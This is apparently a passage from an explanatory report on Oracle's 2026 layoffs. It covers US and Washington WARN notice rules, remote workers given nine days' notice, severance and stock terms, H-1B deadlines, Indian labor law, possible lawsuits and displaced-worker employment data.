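- The employer lays off at least 50 people within 30 days, and they make up at least a third of the workforce.
- It lays off 500 people within 30 days, whatever the size of the workforce.
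- It closes a whole work site and lays off at least 50 people.

Federal law counts layoffs at each site separately. Oracle's 539 layoffs in Kansas City exceed the 500-worker threshold for requiring notice, but its 491 in Washington state do not, so the law would have required notice there only if they made up at least a third of a site's staff.

Washington's own law is stricter. It has no one-third test and may require employers to add together layoffs at different sites, according to Seyfarth's *Workforce Reductions in Washington* (2026). This may be why Oracle's notice covered both remote workers in the state and those at its Seattle offices (RTÉ, *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports*, 2026).

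Federal law allows shorter notice after a natural disaster or when the employer could not reasonably have foreseen the circumstances. A struggling company trying to raise money to avoid closing a site can also qualify. None of these exceptions obviously fits Oracle, whose plans Bloomberg had reported almost four weeks earlier.

The 60 days run until the job ends, which can be long after the last day of work. An employer can comply by sending people home at once and continuing to pay them for two months, an arrangement often called garden leave. LayoffTracker's *Oracle America Inc* (2026) gives an example from Santa Clara, California, where the notice is dated April 1 and the layoffs took effect on June 1, 61 days later.

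An employer can also end the job immediately and pay 60 days' wages and benefits instead. That technically breaks the law, according to the compliance firm J. J. Keller, but the employer has already paid the workers what a court could order.

### Workers who got nine days

Some Oracle employees received far less notice. In April, a group of laid-off US workers published an open letter to the company, *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle* (2026). They wrote that many people had received only nine days' notice because Oracle classed them as remote, in some cases retroactively, while colleagues on the same teams had received WARN notices.

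The group argued that remote workers belong to the site they report to. Federal regulations treat employees who travel or work away from a base similarly, but the wording dates from long before working from home was common and less clearly covers someone who never goes to an office.

Suppose two engineers each earn $3,000 a week and have worked at Oracle for five years, which entitles them to eight weeks' severance. One stays on the payroll until June 1 and the other for nine days.

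| | Paid until June 1 | Paid for nine days |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after March 31 | About $26,600 | About $3,900 |
| Severance | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Total | About $50,600 | About $27,900 |
| Total if Oracle deducts notice pay from severance | About $26,600 | Not applicable |

The last row matters because Oracle adjusted severance in states with notice periods, according to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoff Cuts Ties With 30,000 Workers*. The article doesn't explain how. If Oracle deducted all of the notice pay from severance, the two engineers would end up with about the same amount, and the first would have gained little money from the law. The letter's demand that Oracle pay for the notice period on top of severance suggests that the workers expected a deduction.

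### Severance and stock

Oracle offered its laid-off US workers four weeks of base salary for the first year of service and one week for each further year, up to 26 weeks. An employee needed 23 years of service to reach the maximum. Block gave 20 weeks plus one for each year of service, along with six months of health coverage. The Oracle workers asked for 16 weeks plus two for each year.

| Years of service | Oracle's offer | Block's terms | The Oracle workers' demand |
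|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 weeks | 21 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 5 | 8 weeks | 25 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 10 | 13 weeks | 30 weeks | 36 weeks |
| 23 | 26 weeks | 43 weeks | 62 weeks |

Employees had to sign termination paperwork to receive the money, and the letter objected that the paperwork included a broad release of legal claims. The letter also asked Oracle to count all of a person's years at the company, not just those since their most recent hiring date.

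Many people lost stock as well as their base salary. They immediately forfeited unvested shares, which Oracle had promised them if they stayed until a set date. They kept the shares that had vested, according to People Matters. The letter's signers wrote that managers had told them to think of stock as part of their pay, in place of raises and promotions.

One 30-year veteran suspected that Oracle had picked people with a lot of unvested stock, but said she had no inside knowledge. Choosing the most expensive employees would produce the same pattern, since they usually hold the most stock. The engineer who spoke to ThePrint said recent graduates had lost their jobs too.

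The organizers reported more than 200 confirmed signers and gave Oracle until April 21 to respond. Oracle kept the 26-week cap and the cancellation of unvested stock in its September terms, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Caps Severance At 26 Weeks As Layoffs Sweep India Operations* (2026).

### The deadline for visa holders

For workers on H-1B visas, which tie foreign professionals to a sponsoring employer, the date the job ended could matter more than severance. Immigration rules generally give them up to 60 days after employment ends, or less if their authorized stay runs out sooner, to find a new sponsor, apply for another immigration status or leave the country. The period normally starts after the last day for which the employer pays wages, and severance doesn't extend it.

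Someone whose job ended on April 9, after nine days' notice, would have had until June 8, while a colleague on the payroll until June 1 would have had until July 31. The letter asked Oracle to keep all H-1B employees in active employment until at least June 1. That would have removed the difference and cost less than two months' pay per person.

A former Oracle employee in India told the Press Trust of India that the cuts had disproportionately affected Indians working for the company in the US. He blamed strict US laws on laying off citizens, but the WARN Act does not distinguish by citizenship. He based his account on what friends and personnel staff had told him, and Oracle has not published a breakdown that would confirm or refute it.

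### What Indian law required

India was changing its employment law when Oracle made the cuts. Four new labor codes took effect on November 21, 2025, according to Chambers' *Employment 2026* (2026), and one of them, the Industrial Relations Code, replaced the Industrial Disputes Act of 1947. The central government did not issue the detailed rules for that code until May 8, 2026, in the Ministry of Labour and Employment's *IR Rules 2026* (2026), so much of the debate about Oracle still referred to the old act.

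The 1947 act required an employer that dismissed a "workman" for business reasons after at least a year's service to give notice or pay in place of notice, provide compensation and inform the labor authorities, according to the International Bar Association's *Employment termination in India*. The compensation was 15 days' average pay for each completed year of service, according to the Free Press Journal, and the new code keeps that formula. Neither law covers managers, and whether software engineers count as workmen depends on their actual duties.

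Reports of Oracle's offer in India all include 15 days' pay per year of service, a month's notice pay and payment for unused leave, but they differ on the rest. Business Today's *Oracle layoffs 2026* (2026) relied on a Reddit post that listed a further 15 days per year and a fixed two months' salary. The Press Trust of India report carried by Outlook Business' *Oracle Fires 12,000 in India, More Cuts Expected Within a Month* (2026) mentions the two months but not the second 15 days. For someone with five years' service, the offer would be worth about eight months' pay under the first report and five and a half under the second.

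According to Outlook Business, only people who resigned "voluntarily and amicably" could get the extra money. That condition could help an employer, because people who resign have a weaker claim that they were dismissed. It also makes layoffs harder to distinguish from attrition, although people who resign after learning by email that their job is redundant have hardly left by choice.

An Indian IT workers' union alleged that Oracle had pressured employees to resign without adequate notice, in breach of the 1947 act, according to Careers360. A member of parliament asked the labor ministry to demand an explanation from the company, Lokmat Times reported.

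### Legal claims

No lawsuit over Oracle's March layoffs had become public by early December 2026. *Oracle (Missouri) WARN Act Investigation* (2026), an advertisement for clients by the US law firm Strauss Borrelli, invites the 539 Kansas City workers to get in touch, but it cites no evidence that Oracle gave them less than 60 days' notice. The remote workers seem to have a stronger argument, but some of them may have given up the right to make it by signing the release.

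Washington state law also lets workers sue for up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, and it bars employers from including people on the state's paid family leave in a mass layoff, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The open letter said that Oracle's cuts had included pregnant employees and people on medical leave, without giving numbers or states.

Workers at Meta did sue over the company's 2026 layoffs on similar grounds. Fortune (2026) reported in July that about half of the plaintiffs had taken leave for pregnancy or to care for family. The plaintiffs argued in part that a method of choosing whom to lay off can be illegal if it disproportionately affects a protected group and isn't necessary, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

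### Finding work again

The best official evidence on what happens after a layoff comes from a survey that the US government adds to its monthly household survey every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 because their employer closed, moved, had too little work or abolished their position, so it excludes anyone laid off in March 2026. The table shows results for those who had held the job for at least three years, alongside the previous results from the bureau's *Worker Displacement* (2024).

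| Displaced US workers | Employed in January 2024 | Employed in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Information sector | 47.1% | 76.8% |
| Managers and professionals, all sectors | 63.1% | 65.3% |
| Ages 25 to 54 | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| Ages 55 to 64 | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| Ages 65 and over | 34.4% | 38.6% |

The jump in the information sector is weak evidence that tech workers fared better, because the 2024 figure represents only about 111,000 people, probably a few dozen respondents in a survey of some 60,000 households. Many of those people had worked for telephone companies, and their new jobs could be in any industry. The figures for managers and professionals are based on a much larger group and barely changed.

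These percentages also don't measure how fast people found work. Someone who lost a job in January 2023 had three years to find another before the latest survey, while someone laid off in December 2025 had a few weeks.

Pay got worse even though the overall employment rate held steady. About 49% of people who had gone from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. The bureau's summary gives no separate figure for tech.

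About 42% of workers whose positions had been abolished had received written advance notice. The share of them who were working again was not statistically different from the share among those without written notice. Notice may still have helped them find work sooner or avoid a gap in pay, which this comparison would not show.

Tech unemployment was fairly low before the March cuts. According to TechIntelPro's *CompTIA* (2026), the trade association CompTIA put it at 3.6% in January 2026, compared with 4.3% for all US workers. CompTIA also counted 220,420 new tech job postings, 13% more than in December. But a laid-off programmer who takes a job in a shop no longer counts as unemployed, and a posting may never lead to a hire. Young developers also had fewer openings than experienced ones.

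Figures from after the layoffs cover workers in every industry. In April, 27.4% of unemployed Americans had been out of work for 27 weeks or longer and 18.2% for 15 to 26 weeks, according to Multi-Housing News' *2026 Employment Update* (2026), which mislabels these as weeks worked. Oracle's severance would have lasted 15 weeks for an employee with 12 years' service. The April figures can't show how many such employees would have used up that severance before finding a job, because a count of people unemployed at one moment includes most of those who search for months but few of those who find work within days.
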